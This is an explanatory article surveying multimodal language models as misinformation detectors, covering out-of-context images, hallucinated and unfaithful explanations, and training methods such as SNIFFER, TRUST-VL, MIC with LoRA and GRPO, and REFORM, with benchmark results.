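# Multimodal language models as misinformation detectors: explanations, cost and hallucinated evidence

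## What these detectors are asked to judge

A multimodal large language model takes images, and sometimes video or audio, as well as text, and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Researchers now use such models as misinformation detectors by giving them a social media post that combines words with a picture and asking whether the post is misleading, and why. The label the model returns, such as true or false, is the verdict, and the reason it gives is the explanation. A detector is any system that labels posts, whether one model or a pipeline of several, and many older detectors gave a verdict with no explanation.

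Misinformation detectors are asked to judge posts like one from August 2026, just after a flash flood struck the border between Nepal and China. The post was a video with a caption that reported at least eight deaths in Nepal and damage to roads and energy sites. In *Fact-Check*, Anika K (2026) describes how fact-checkers at the Indian news site The Quint ran reverse image searches, which find pages containing the same or a similar image, on screenshots from the video. The first clip led to posts from 3 July 2021 about a mudslide in Atami, Japan, after heavy rain. The second probably showed a mudslide in the Russian city of Tyrnyauz in July 2025. A simpler version of the post would be one still photograph of Atami in 2021 with a caption that puts the scene in Nepal in 2026. The photograph would be authentic, and Nepal did have a deadly flood, but the post would be false because the caption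 gives the wrong place and date for the photograph.

### Kinds of multimodal misinformation

The same disaster produced all the main kinds of misinformation within about a day. Nicholas described them on 27 August 2026 in *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, written for the fact-checking desk of the Australian news agency AAP. One Facebook user posted a genuine video of the landslide with the claim that the disaster was "made by HAARP", a research facility that the University of Alaska Fairbanks operates. This is false text, since only the words are wrong. HAARP cannot control the weather, as Full Fact's *HAARP didn’t cause the flood on the Nepal-Tibet border* (2026) explains. Another user posted a before-and-after picture of a wrecked town. An invisible watermark confirmed that it came from an OpenAI image generator, so it is an altered or generated image. The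 Atami footage also appeared in a Facebook post with more than 360,000 views, mirrored but otherwise unaltered. It is an out-of-context image, meaning an authentic image presented with a false account of its event, place or time.

Real posts combine these kinds of misinformation. Nicholas also found a clip of a 2025 mudslide in India with a caption claiming thousands of deaths in Nepal and China, when the confirmed toll in Nepal was 160, with 558 people believed missing. The footage was out of context and the text was false.

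Using an image out of context takes little technical skill, as *COSMOS* (2021) points out, because the poster only has to find a picture of another event. It has also been very common, at least among the claims that fact-checkers take up. For *AMMeBa*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) asked trained raters to label claims from 135,838 English-language fact-checks published up to November 2023. About 80% of the recent claims relied on an image, video or audio. Simple methods still accounted for most of the image claims when the collection ended. The most common was what they call context manipulation, a false statement about when or where a picture was taken, who is in it or what is happening. AI-generated images were rare until the spring of 2023. Citing that survey, Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025) write in *COVE* that out-of-context images made up more than 40% of the visual misinformation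 that fact-checkers examined in 2023.

Those shares depend a good deal on who selects the cases. In *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026) collected 26,979 posts with images that users of X had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's crowd-sourced correction system, and sorted them into 25 mechanisms. Mismatches of event, identity, place or time ranked first in a sample of fact-checkers' cases from AMMeBa, but third in the Community Notes posts. The most common category in those posts was "slanted", meaning a picture that gives a biased or exaggerated impression of the claim, such as a screenshot about a regional block on the DeepSeek app under a post announcing a ban on all Apple and Google devices. Decorative pictures ranked second. A language model, Qwen3.5 27B, did the labelling, and two of the researchers judged 79.3% of its labels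 correct in a sample they checked. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the difference in ranking looks too large to be explained by labelling errors. A detector built only for out-of-context images probably suits a fact-checker's caseload better than it suits misleading posts on X in general.

### Why checking the words or the picture alone fails

A system that checks only the text of the Nepal caption finds news reports of a flash flood in Nepal, with deaths and damage, and passes the post. A system that looks for forgery finds no pasted edges or watermark, because the photograph is not forged. Both findings are correct, but the post is false because it presents the photograph as a picture of that flood.

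*The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of detectors built on vision-language models, makes the argument formally. Let $\phi(T)$ be a numerical summary of a post's text and $\psi(V)$ one of its image. If the post is fake because $\phi(T)$ and $\psi(V)$ disagree, no function of the text alone or of the image alone is enough to detect it.

The formula is correct but incomplete, as the flood post shows. Readers would expect a caption about a Nepalese flood to accompany footage of a mudslide tearing through hillside houses, and a system that measures only whether the text and image agree would pass the post too. Catching it requires knowing that the same footage was online five years earlier, which neither the text nor the image reveals. So it is unsurprising that, in the work Tonglet and colleagues review, models with access to external evidence do better than models that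 see only the image and its caption.

### How the model reads a post

Most current multimodal models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient. Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the steps. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. It then revises each vector using the others, so that it can represent a patch of brown pixels as part of a river rather than a wall. The projector converts the results into visual tokens, which are vectors in the format the language model uses for text. A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes; for text, it is a word or part of one.

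*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, encodes images. The encoder divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide. A street sign or number plate is often the best clue to where a photograph was taken, but it can easily be smaller than that, and its lettering then shares one token with whatever surrounds it.

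A few recent models do without the separate encoder. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, studied two of them, Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, which feed patches of pixels almost directly into the language model. In Gemma-4 12B, the internal representation of a picture stayed nearly the same through the first 12 of 48 layers whether the picture came with a matching caption, a wrong caption or none. The early layers had in effect learned to act as an encoder. This suggests that when a post has a doubtful caption, the model works out much of what is in the picture before the caption has any real influence.

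From there on the model does one thing. It takes the visual tokens $V$ and the text tokens $T$ (the caption plus an instruction such as "is this post misleading, and why?"), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. For an answer of $L$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_L$:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_L \mid V, T) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(w_j \mid V, T, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})$$

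The model generates both its verdict, such as "false", and the explanation that follows by predicting probable text. This process does not open web pages or confirm that the objects mentioned in the answer are in the picture. The model can write "the road markings are typical of Japan" because that sentence is probable at that point in the answer, and can write it just as fluently when the photograph shows no road. Any check has to come from a tool the system calls, a second model, or a person.

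Earlier detectors did not have this problem, because they gave no reasons. According to Ai and colleagues, one network turned the text into features and another did the same for the image. Later systems fused the two sets of features, and a classifier returned a single probability that the post was fake. *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (2024) describes how researchers tended to build separate tools for separate kinds of misinformation, some to score how well an image fit its caption and others to look for traces of forgery. The *COSMOS* project of 2021, which its developers presented as the first automated method for out-of-context images, compared two captions attached to the same picture and flagged the picture if both referred to the same object in it but described different events. It reached over 85% accuracy, but for the flood photograph somebody would have had to supply the Atami caption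 first.

### The task, stated formally

Ai and colleagues write the newer task as a joint prediction. A detector receives a post $x$, the claim $c$ it makes and, optionally, outside context $\kappa$ such as search results or a timeline. It has to return a verdict $y$ and an explanation $R$:

$$(\hat{y}, \hat{R}) = \arg\max_{y,\,R} P_\theta(y, R \mid x, c, \kappa)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and the equation selects the verdict and explanation with the highest joint probability under the model. In their version, $R$ should point to specific passages of text, video frames or image regions so that a reader can look them up, but many detectors return plain prose instead.

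The model writes either the verdict $y$ or the explanation $R$ first. If the verdict comes first, the model generates it with probability $P(y \mid x, c, \kappa)$ and then generates the explanation with probability $P(R \mid x, c, \kappa, y)$, so the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. If the explanation comes first, the verdict has probability $P(y \mid x, c, \kappa, R)$, so the explanation can influence it. The explanation may still have no influence if the model would have answered "false" whatever it wrote beforehand.

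### Hallucination, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can go wrong in several easily confused ways, which the flood photograph helps distinguish. Suppose the detector correctly reaches a verdict of false in each case.

A hallucination is a statement in the model's output that the image, the retrieved sources or the facts do not support. For example, a detector might write that a shop sign in the photograph is in Japanese when the photograph contains no sign. If the detector offers that statement as a reason, it is hallucinated evidence. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into conflicts with the input, such as the missing sign, and conflicts with established knowledge, such as identifying the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids. Dating the Atami mudslide to 2019 would also be a conflict with established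 knowledge. The survey calls conflicts with the input "faithfulness hallucinations", an unfortunate term because faithfulness has a different meaning in work on explanations.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that led to the decision. If the detector cites the 2021 news reports from Atami, but answered "false" only because its training examples with dramatic disaster footage were mostly false, its explanation is unfaithful, even though what it says about the world is accurate. The paper defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. "The roofs and the retaining walls look Japanese" would persuade many readers, whether or not those features affected the verdict.

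These properties come apart in every direction. A detector might misread a smear of mud as Japanese lettering and answer "false" on the strength of it; its explanation would then be faithful, plausible and hallucinated. Ai and colleagues propose two conditions that a good rationale should meet, and the same case shows a limit of them. The model must actually have used $R$, and $R$ must raise the probability of the verdict by at least some margin $\epsilon$:

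$$P_\theta(y \mid x, c, \kappa, R) - P_\theta(y \mid x, c, \kappa, \varnothing) \ge \epsilon$$

The imaginary lettering passes both. Both conditions concern the model's own probabilities, so somebody still has to compare $R$ with the photograph.

Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the conclusions can vary with the task and the model. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) treat the explanation as a hypothesis about the model. They edit the image to change what the model cited and check whether its answer changes. For the flood photograph, they would change the color of the roofs.

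### Where the facts come from, and where the model sits

A detector can get the fact that the photograph shows Atami in two ways. It can look the fact up, for instance by reverse image search, and the pages and images it finds and reads before judging are called retrieved evidence. Or the language model may recall the fact from training, which is called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters. Tonglet and colleagues deliberately use both.

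Parametric knowledge is quick to use and needs no search engine, but it doesn't extend past the training data. The training data of a model trained in 2025 may well cover the Atami mudslide but cannot cover a flood in August 2026. Borenstein and colleagues gave this limit as one reason for choosing a labelling model released well after the last post in their collection. Parametric knowledge also comes with no source to check, so a true fact and an invented one look the same in the explanation.

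A language model can play three roles in a detector. It can be the judge, after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on posts with known labels, so that it writes the verdict and usually the reason itself. It can also supply information to a smaller classifier that gives the verdict. In one version of COVE, for example, the language model Llama 3 works out seven facts about a picture, including its source, date and location, and DeBERTa, a much smaller text model, compares them with the caption and gives the verdict. Or it can be an agent, a model that chooses and carries out actions, such as searches, before answering. Given the flood photograph, an agent could run the reverse image search itself, open the 2021 reports and compare the dates. Its explanation could then cite a page that exists, but the model would still generate its description of that page one token at a time,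 and the description could be wrong.

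## Detectors trained to state a verdict and a reason

General-purpose multimodal models were bad at recognising out-of-context images when researchers first tested them. In *SNIFFER*, Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested InstructBLIP, an open model that joins an image encoder to a language model with 13 billion parameters. It labelled 47.4% of the test posts correctly, when guessing would get about 50%, and caught only 4.6% of the false ones because it called almost everything genuine. Qi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it to judge such posts and to write a reason with each verdict. Most later detectors have used the same approach with different training data.

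The posts came from NewsCLIPpings, a dataset of photographs and captions from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. Its creators made the false posts automatically by replacing a caption's photograph with a similar one from another event. The dataset has a label for every post but no explanation of what is wrong with the false ones, so Qi and colleagues had to produce those explanations themselves.

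### SNIFFER: two stages of training, two checks

SNIFFER's fine-tuning has two stages. Both change only InstructBLIP's version of the projector.

The first stage teaches InstructBLIP to name the people in news photographs. When it described news photographs with people in them, the model used a specific name only 27% of the time and otherwise wrote "man" or "woman", which is useless when a false post has swapped one politician for another. Qi and colleagues trained it on about 368,000 news photographs, asking for a brief description of each and using the published caption as the correct answer.

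The second stage trains the detector to give a verdict and a reason, using 35,536 false posts and as many genuine ones. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the reasons for the false posts. For each post, it received the false caption, the photograph's original caption and a rough description of the picture by InstructBLIP, and had to name the one element, such as the person, place or time, that most likely differed. In one example from its instructions, the description mentions a man in a suit at a podium, the original caption names the British minister Chris Huhne and the false caption names Urs Rohner of Credit Suisse. The expected answer is that the person in the image is Chris Huhne.

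This method produced thousands of explanations cheaply, but the target sentences take their facts from a caption that SNIFFER never sees, whether or not the picture contains enough to establish them. Training on such sentences could teach a model to recognise Huhne, but it could also teach it to guess a name for a man in a suit and state it confidently. Qi and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, since after the second stage the model named the mismatched people or places less often and was more accurate when it did.

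SNIFFER runs an internal check and an external check on each new post. The internal check compares the picture with the caption, using a Google tool that lists the people and things it recognises in the picture. The external check runs a reverse image search and has the language model compare the caption with text from the pages it returns. The language model then uses both results to write a final verdict and explanation. One caption placed the politician Nick Clegg and two party colleagues in Oldham. SNIFFER's explanation was that the picture showed the tennis player Tim Henman, and that the web pages carrying it, which a reader could look up, were about the funeral of another player, Elena Baltacha.

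SNIFFER reached 88.4% accuracy on NewsCLIPpings, against 84.7% for the best earlier detector. The web evidence contributed very little to this, since a version with both training stages and the recognised names but no web pages reached 88.2%. A version that judged only by the web pages caught 92.9% of the false posts but cleared just 76.0% of the genuine ones. Fewer than 60% of the posts had any retrieved evidence, and a genuine caption often looked unsupported because the search had missed the page that supported it.

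SNIFFER's lead over general models has since shrunk. It beat GPT-4V by 11 points on a sample of 400 posts, but in a 2025 comparison on the full test set it beat GPT-4o by about two points. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning (2026)*, a study in three countries, still built its fact-checking chatbot around SNIFFER's two checks.

### TRUST-VL: joint training on several kinds of falsehood

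In *TRUST-VL*, Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025), from the same group in Singapore, tested SNIFFER on falsehoods it had not trained on, and it fell to roughly the level of guessing on most of them. They argue that models trained on a single task overfit to it. To test this, they trained copies of LLaVA, a general model, on textual, visual or cross-modal falsehoods alone and one copy on an even mix, each on 60,000 examples. The copies trained on one kind generally did well on it and struggled with the others, while the copy trained on the mix did better across all of them.

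TRUST-VL applies this at full scale. It has a 13-billion-parameter language model, reads the post along with retrieved evidence, and trains on false claims, altered or generated pictures, and out-of-context images together. This mixture is difficult because spotting a face swap depends on tiny irregularities in the skin, while spotting an out-of-context image depends on who and what the picture shows. Yan and colleagues worried that adding features for face forgery would make the model worse at everything else.

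TRUST-VL uses a module called the Question-Aware Visual Amplifier, which starts with 32 vectors learned in training. The vectors first exchange information with the text of a question written for one kind of falsehood. The module then uses them to extract the image features relevant to that question. The language model receives the 32 resulting vectors alongside the ordinary visual tokens, so the same photograph yields different extra tokens depending on the question. Removing the module cut accuracy on altered faces from 88.5% to 72.8%, with smaller losses elsewhere. Posts on a real platform aren't labelled with the question to ask, but this may not be a large problem, since TRUST-VL scored 87.3% on MMFakeBench, a test set that mixes the kinds of falsehood.

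The training data, TRUST-Instruct, consists of 198,253 worked answers. Each first lists the factual claims in the text, then describes the picture, goes through steps specific to the kind of falsehood, and finally concludes "Real" or "Fake".

Yan and colleagues compared TRUST-VL with other detectors and general models, including OpenAI's o1. They trained it on data from the first four test sets below, but not the last three.

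| Test set | What is false | SNIFFER | o1 | TRUST-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | mixed | 51.4% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| Factify2 | the text | 61.0% | 96.9% | 99.5% |
| DGM4-Face | the face in the picture | 47.2% | 50.1% | 88.5% |
| NewsCLIPpings | the pairing | 88.9% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| MOCHEG | the text | 53.8% | 81.5% | 82.8% |
| Fakeddit-M | the picture | 53.5% | 73.3% | 82.5% |
| VERITE | the pairing | 72.5% | 71.8% | 73.8% |

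TRUST-VL averages about 86%, against 78% for o1, but its lead drops below four points without the altered faces, where o1 did no better than chance. The sets TRUST-VL was not trained on have 400 posts each, and on both MOCHEG and VERITE it beat the best rival by only five posts. VERITE consists of real out-of-context posts, and TRUST-VL got about a quarter of them wrong. Its clear gain outside its training data was on Fakeddit-M, a set of digitally edited pictures from Reddit, where it beat the best rival by about five points.

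Training the model to write reasons also improved its verdicts. A version that learned only to answer "real" or "fake" was 4 to 12 points less accurate on the four familiar sets. However, TRUST-VL may not base its verdicts on the reasons it writes. When Yan and colleagues replaced all the retrieved evidence for NewsCLIPpings with irrelevant material, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 82.0%, so some verdicts depended on the evidence but most evidently did not.

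### MIC: the right event with one wrong detail

SNIFFER looks for a photograph of the wrong event. Image generators make a narrower kind of falsehood easy, in which the picture seems to show the claimed event but contains a detail that could not have been there. In a Nigerian case, a fact-checker exposed a generated photograph of Muslims praying on a road in Abuja by knowing the country's driving rules. Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *MIC*, built a detector for such pictures in September 2026. It starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, and its answers have five fields:

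- a reasoning trace, in which the model works through the picture and the claim;
- the verdict, "consistent" or "inconsistent";
- the type of inconsistency, from a list of nine;
- a description of the visual element that is wrong;
- an explanation, from knowledge of the world, of why that element conflicts with the claim.

One claim describes a protest near the Red Fort in New Delhi against a new citizenship law. The edited picture shows a German placard in place of an English one. The correct verdict is "inconsistent", the type is signage, the visual element is the German placard, and the explanation is that a placard there would normally be in English, Hindi or Urdu. If a picture fits its claim, the last three fields contain "None".

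The fields come in that order, so only the reasoning trace can affect the verdict. A busy fact-checker would probably read the description and the explanation, but these may repeat the trace or justify a verdict that the model reached some other way.

#### The benchmark

No existing collection had enough examples of this kind with explanations attached, so Zeng and colleagues made one, MIC-Bench. They began with 16,000 New York Times photographs and captions. GPT-4o-mini and then GPT-5.5 picked out pictures with a clearly visible element that an edit could turn into a contradiction. GPT-5.5 then wrote an editing instruction, and the image model GPT-Image-1.5 carried it out without changing the rest of the picture. The edited elements fall into nine types: clothing, flags, gestures, signage, architecture, infrastructure, technology, branding and environment. The benchmark has 4,406 claims,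 each paired with both the authentic photograph and an edited copy, for a total of 8,812 claim-image pairs.

The training claims date from 2010 to 2017 and the test claims from 2018 to 2021. Half of the test uses replacement elements that also appear in training, but in new pictures. The other half uses only elements absent from training, such as the flags of other countries.

#### Fine-tuning with LoRA

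MIC's training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce reference answers one token at a time. For an input $x$ and a reference answer $y_1, \dots, y_L$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the next token. The loss is small when the model finds every token of the reference likely.

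Zeng and colleagues don't adjust all the weights to achieve this. They use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large matrix $W$. LoRA replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,UV$$

where $U$ is a tall, thin matrix with $r$ columns and $V$ a short, wide one with $r$ rows. Their product has the same shape as $W$ but far fewer numbers to learn. MIC uses $r = 64$ and $\alpha = 128$, so the correction counts double, and applies it in the image encoder, the projector and the language model.

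In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is summed over all the tokens of a long answer, and the verdict is only a word or so of it. A wrong verdict therefore adds little more to the loss than an unexpected word in the explanation. An answer that is right in substance but worded differently from the reference also adds to the loss.

#### Scoring answers against each other with GRPO

The next stage of training grades whole answers. It uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several sampled answers against each other. For each picture and claim, the model writes eight answers, and a program gives each one a reward. If the picture really is inconsistent with the claim, the reward is

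$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.35\,R_{\text{ver}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{type}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{desc}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{exp}}$$

The format reward $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the program can read all the fields and 0 otherwise. The verdict and type rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards for the visual description and the explanation measure how close each text is in meaning to its reference, by comparing numerical summaries of the two. Suppose an answer is readable and has the right verdict but the wrong type, with similarities of 0.6 for the description and 0.4 for the explanation. Its total reward is 0.10 + 0.35 + 0 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.60.

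If the picture is consistent with the claim, only the format and verdict count, so the reward can't exceed 0.45. This does no harm, because GRPO compares answers only with others to the same question. It turns each reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Yeh, Li and colleagues (2026) use GRPO for a related detector in *Evidence-Grounded Forensic Reasoning for Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, and write out the formula for the standard deviation, which divides by $G$.

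If a group of four answers has rewards of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, the mean is 0.6. The differences from the mean are −0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0.2, so the standard deviation is √(0.24/4), or about 0.245. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82. Training makes the last two answers more likely and the first one much less likely. It does not push the second answer in either direction, even though that could be the answer above with the correct verdict. The same answer would have had a positive advantage if the other three had been worse.

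The update also has a brake. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the earlier weights that serve as the reference. Training maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,A_i\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho_i$ between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c = 0.2$, a good answer earns no further credit once it has become 20% more likely, so one lucky group cannot pull the model far. MIC also has a small penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. Yeh and colleagues set theirs to zero, because they expect the model to change a great deal.

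GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, because every advantage is zero. Yeh and colleagues found a version of this problem with authentic posts, where the sampled answers tend to score alike, so they drew extra samples for the groups with the most errors.

The reward can cover more than verdicts and explanations. *FactGuard (2026)*, a detector for misleading videos, trains an agent with GRPO and rewards how the agent uses its tools as well as its decision.

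#### Results on MIC-Bench

Zeng and colleagues report macro-F1, which prevents a detector from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. For each verdict, precision is the share of pairs given that verdict for which it is correct, and recall is the share of pairs with that true verdict that the detector labels correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the verdicts. The table shows macro-F1 and the share of inconsistent pictures whose type the model named correctly. "Seen" and "unseen" refer to the replacement elements.

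| Model | Macro-F1, seen | Macro-F1, unseen | Type correct, seen | Type correct, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIFFER | 46.69 | 44.07 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53.89 | 53.00 | 11.52 | 12.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no extra training | 58.90 | 59.44 | 19.06 | 19.63 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 90.21 | 86.15 | 86.77 | 74.50 |
| MIC (fine-tuned, then GRPO) | 94.88 | 90.26 | 89.76 | 78.65 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised macro-F1 by about 31 points on the seen elements. GRPO added another 4.67 points on those and 4.11 on the unseen ones. It also improved the type predictions and brought the descriptions and explanations closer to the references. Zeng and colleagues also tried replacing GRPO with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, using the same fine-tuned model and rewards. The texts mostly came closer to the references, but macro-F1 fell to about 75.

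Much of MIC's 41-point lead over GPT-5.4-mini on MIC-Bench probably comes from having learned that benchmark's edits. GPT-5.4-mini, the small version of its family, had no training on this task and erred mostly by missing subtle edits. Zeng and colleagues tested no larger closed model. They also ran both models on 100 pairs from MiRAGeNews, an independent collection of generated news, after checking by hand that the false pairs contained an inconsistency such as a wrong flag or police uniform. MIC scored 95.0 there and GPT-5.4-mini 93.0, a difference of about two pairs.

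#### Is MIC just detecting AI images?

The AI image model GPT-Image-1.5 generated or edited every inconsistent picture in MIC-Bench and none of the consistent ones. A detector could therefore in principle score very well by recognising traces of the model, without reading the claim.

Zeng and colleagues tested in several ways whether the model was relying on shortcuts. When they removed the claim, macro-F1 and the quality of the explanations fell, which should not happen if the model relied only on AI traces. When they replaced the picture with a black canvas, the results fell further, particularly for the types and descriptions, so the captions alone are not enough to determine the answer either.

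The most direct test used 200 claims for which both pictures came from another image generator, FLUX.2. The consistent pictures included a harmless added detail, such as a yellow taxi outside New York's City Hall. MIC scored 84.93, against 53.21 for GPT-5.4-mini, so it does judge whether the details fit the claim. It scored lower than on the main benchmark, where the loophole may have raised its score, although the change of generator could also explain part of the drop.

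The choice of image generator affects MIC's performance. When Zeng and colleagues had FLUX.2 carry out the benchmark's own edit instructions, MIC still beat the other models but did noticeably worse than on pictures from GPT-Image-1.5. They suspect that fine-tuning had partly adapted it to the look of its training images. Events from 2026 were also harder. On pictures from 25 of them, MIC again came first, but with smaller gains in naming the type, describing the element and explaining the conflict. MIC has no search tool, so it can only explain recent events using what it learned in training.

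MIC also copes only partly with types of inconsistency absent from its training data. A version trained without any flags or signage still reached a macro-F1 of 83.86 on those two types, but identified the type correctly in only 46% of cases. A correct verdict also does not guarantee a true reason. In 5 of 30 failures that Zeng and colleagues examined, MIC cited something that was not in the picture.

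#### Why SNIFFER does badly on this task

SNIFFER's macro-F1 on MIC-Bench is lower than that of the untrained Qwen model. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to SNIFFER's assumptions. It was trained on authentic photographs of the wrong event, where the person, place or occasion in the picture differs from the caption. In MIC-Bench, all of these match. For example, a photograph may show the right protest with only the language on a placard changed. A model trained to detect a different event will miss that change.

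The external check would probably make matters worse, because a reverse image search for the edited picture should find the original photograph on a page that confirms the caption.

The reverse transfer looks just as doubtful. With the Atami photograph, MIC would have to identify the roofs or road signs as Japanese, and if mud covers them, it has no evidence to use.

### Pointing at the altered face or word

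MIC describes the offending element in words, while another group of detectors marks its position. Their task is detecting and grounding multi-modal media manipulation (DGM4). As *Bridging Pixels and Words (2026)* summarises it, a detector must judge whether a post is authentic, draw a box around the altered part of the image and mark the altered words of the text. The dataset has 230,000 news posts, many with a swapped or edited face, a replaced caption or a few changed words. HAMMER, the first detector for the task, gave boxes and labels but no explanation.

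Two systems from 2026 add the explanation and train it with GRPO. One, by Yeh and colleagues, states its conclusion first, including the coordinates of the altered face and the position of the altered words. It then describes the picture and the text separately, compares them and cites its evidence. The evidence has to give the same coordinates as the conclusion, and one of the five rewards is for that match. For a post whose caption reads "have given the scheme a bad name", the detector boxed the altered face and marked "bad" as the altered word. GRPO hardly changed the accuracy of its verdicts (90.65% before, 90.82% after). After GRPO, the model found more of the altered words but also marked more unaltered ones.

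This corrects explanations that describe one part of the picture while the box is around another. It doesn't make the explanations faithful, because the verdict still comes first and the reward teaches the model to write evidence that agrees with that verdict.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection*, separate the verdict and the reason even further. In their detector, REFORM, two components write the verdict and the reason in parallel, without access to each other's output. To keep them in agreement, a small classifier identifies the kind of manipulation the reason describes, and training rewards the model if this matches the verdict. Learning to write reasons still helped. When the model was trained on one newspaper, it raised average accuracy over five news outlets from 84.88% to 87.76%.

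That result is relevant to TRUST-VL too. REFORM's verdicts improved even though its written reasons cannot affect them when it judges a post, so the benefit must come from what the shared parts of the model learned during training. A detector's improvement after learning to explain itself is therefore weak evidence that its explanations describe how it decides.

Marking the exact words is harder than giving a verdict. Prasad and Chakravarthi (2026), in *MiD-VLM*, used LoRA to adapt Qwen2-VL-7B to captions that misrepresent the whole scene. The model distinguished manipulated posts from authentic ones with an F1 of 0.968, but the version that was best at marking words marked none in 207 of the 446 manipulated posts. They suggest that the part of the model that marks words receives only a summary of the whole post, which may be enough to detect a mismatch but not to locate it.

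All of these detectors assume that somebody altered something, or that the mismatch is visible within the post. The Atami photograph has no altered region for them to put a box around. In *CORE*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) loosen the assumption a little by looking for conflicts with common knowledge as well as between picture and text. But Amarasinghe, Singh and Singh (2026) argue in *D-SECURE* that a detector that examines only the post's own content can find local inconsistencies without establishing whether the post is true.

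### Who writes the training explanations

Larger models write nearly all the explanations used to train these detectors, usually with the correct answer supplied beforehand. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for TRUST-VL. When its conclusion disagreed with the correct label, Yan and colleagues added hints based on the label until the two agreed. Yeh and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B the true findings and asked it for evidence that fits them. Wang and colleagues did much the same with InternVL3.5-30B. For MIC-Bench, GPT-5.5 drafted each explanation along with the editing instruction, before the edited picture existed.

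The detectors thus learn from texts that justify a known verdict. This is a sensible way to get fluent and mostly accurate explanations, but it gives the detectors no examples of someone starting with an open question and changing their mind because of what they found.

People check part of the output. Yan and colleagues inspected a sample of TRUST-Instruct by hand, and 98.5% passed. Yeh and colleagues filtered their data with automatic rules and a second model, and people looked at the flagged cases. For MIC-Bench, two annotators reviewed each of the 1,533 candidate test claims and checked the main facts against outside sources. They rejected 132, or about 9%, because the picture looked unrealistic, the edit had not come out as intended or the explanation was wrong. This review covered only the test claims. Annotators also revised GPT-5.5's reasoning traces, and this may have caught some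 of the same faults in the training data. Training on any they missed would teach the model to describe things that are not in the picture.

Wang and colleagues had people audit 350 of their machine-written reasons without knowing how each had been produced. The reasons mentioned 83.7% of the known visual evidence and 82.2% of the textual evidence. These figures measure omissions but don't count anything the reasons made up. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 30-billion-parameter model that had written the reasons with one a tenth of its size and retrained REFORM, the detector's accuracy fell by only 0.84 points. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, which is true of its verdicts. But it also means that a detector's accuracy reveals little about the quality of the explanations it learned from.

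## Small classifiers that take a language model's advice

In most of the detectors described so far, one fine-tuned model writes both the verdict and the reason. In another design, a large general-purpose model, with no training on the task, writes observations about a post. A much smaller classifier, trained on labelled posts, then uses the post and the observations to give the verdict.

### A poor judge with useful reasons

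The design comes from work on text alone. *Bad Actor, Good Advisor* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues, AAAI 2024) compared how well GPT-3.5 and BERT, a small text model from Google, could detect fake news. BERT was fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled items. With the best of four kinds of prompt, GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 of 0.725 on Chinese items and 0.702 on English ones, while BERT reached 0.753 and 0.765.

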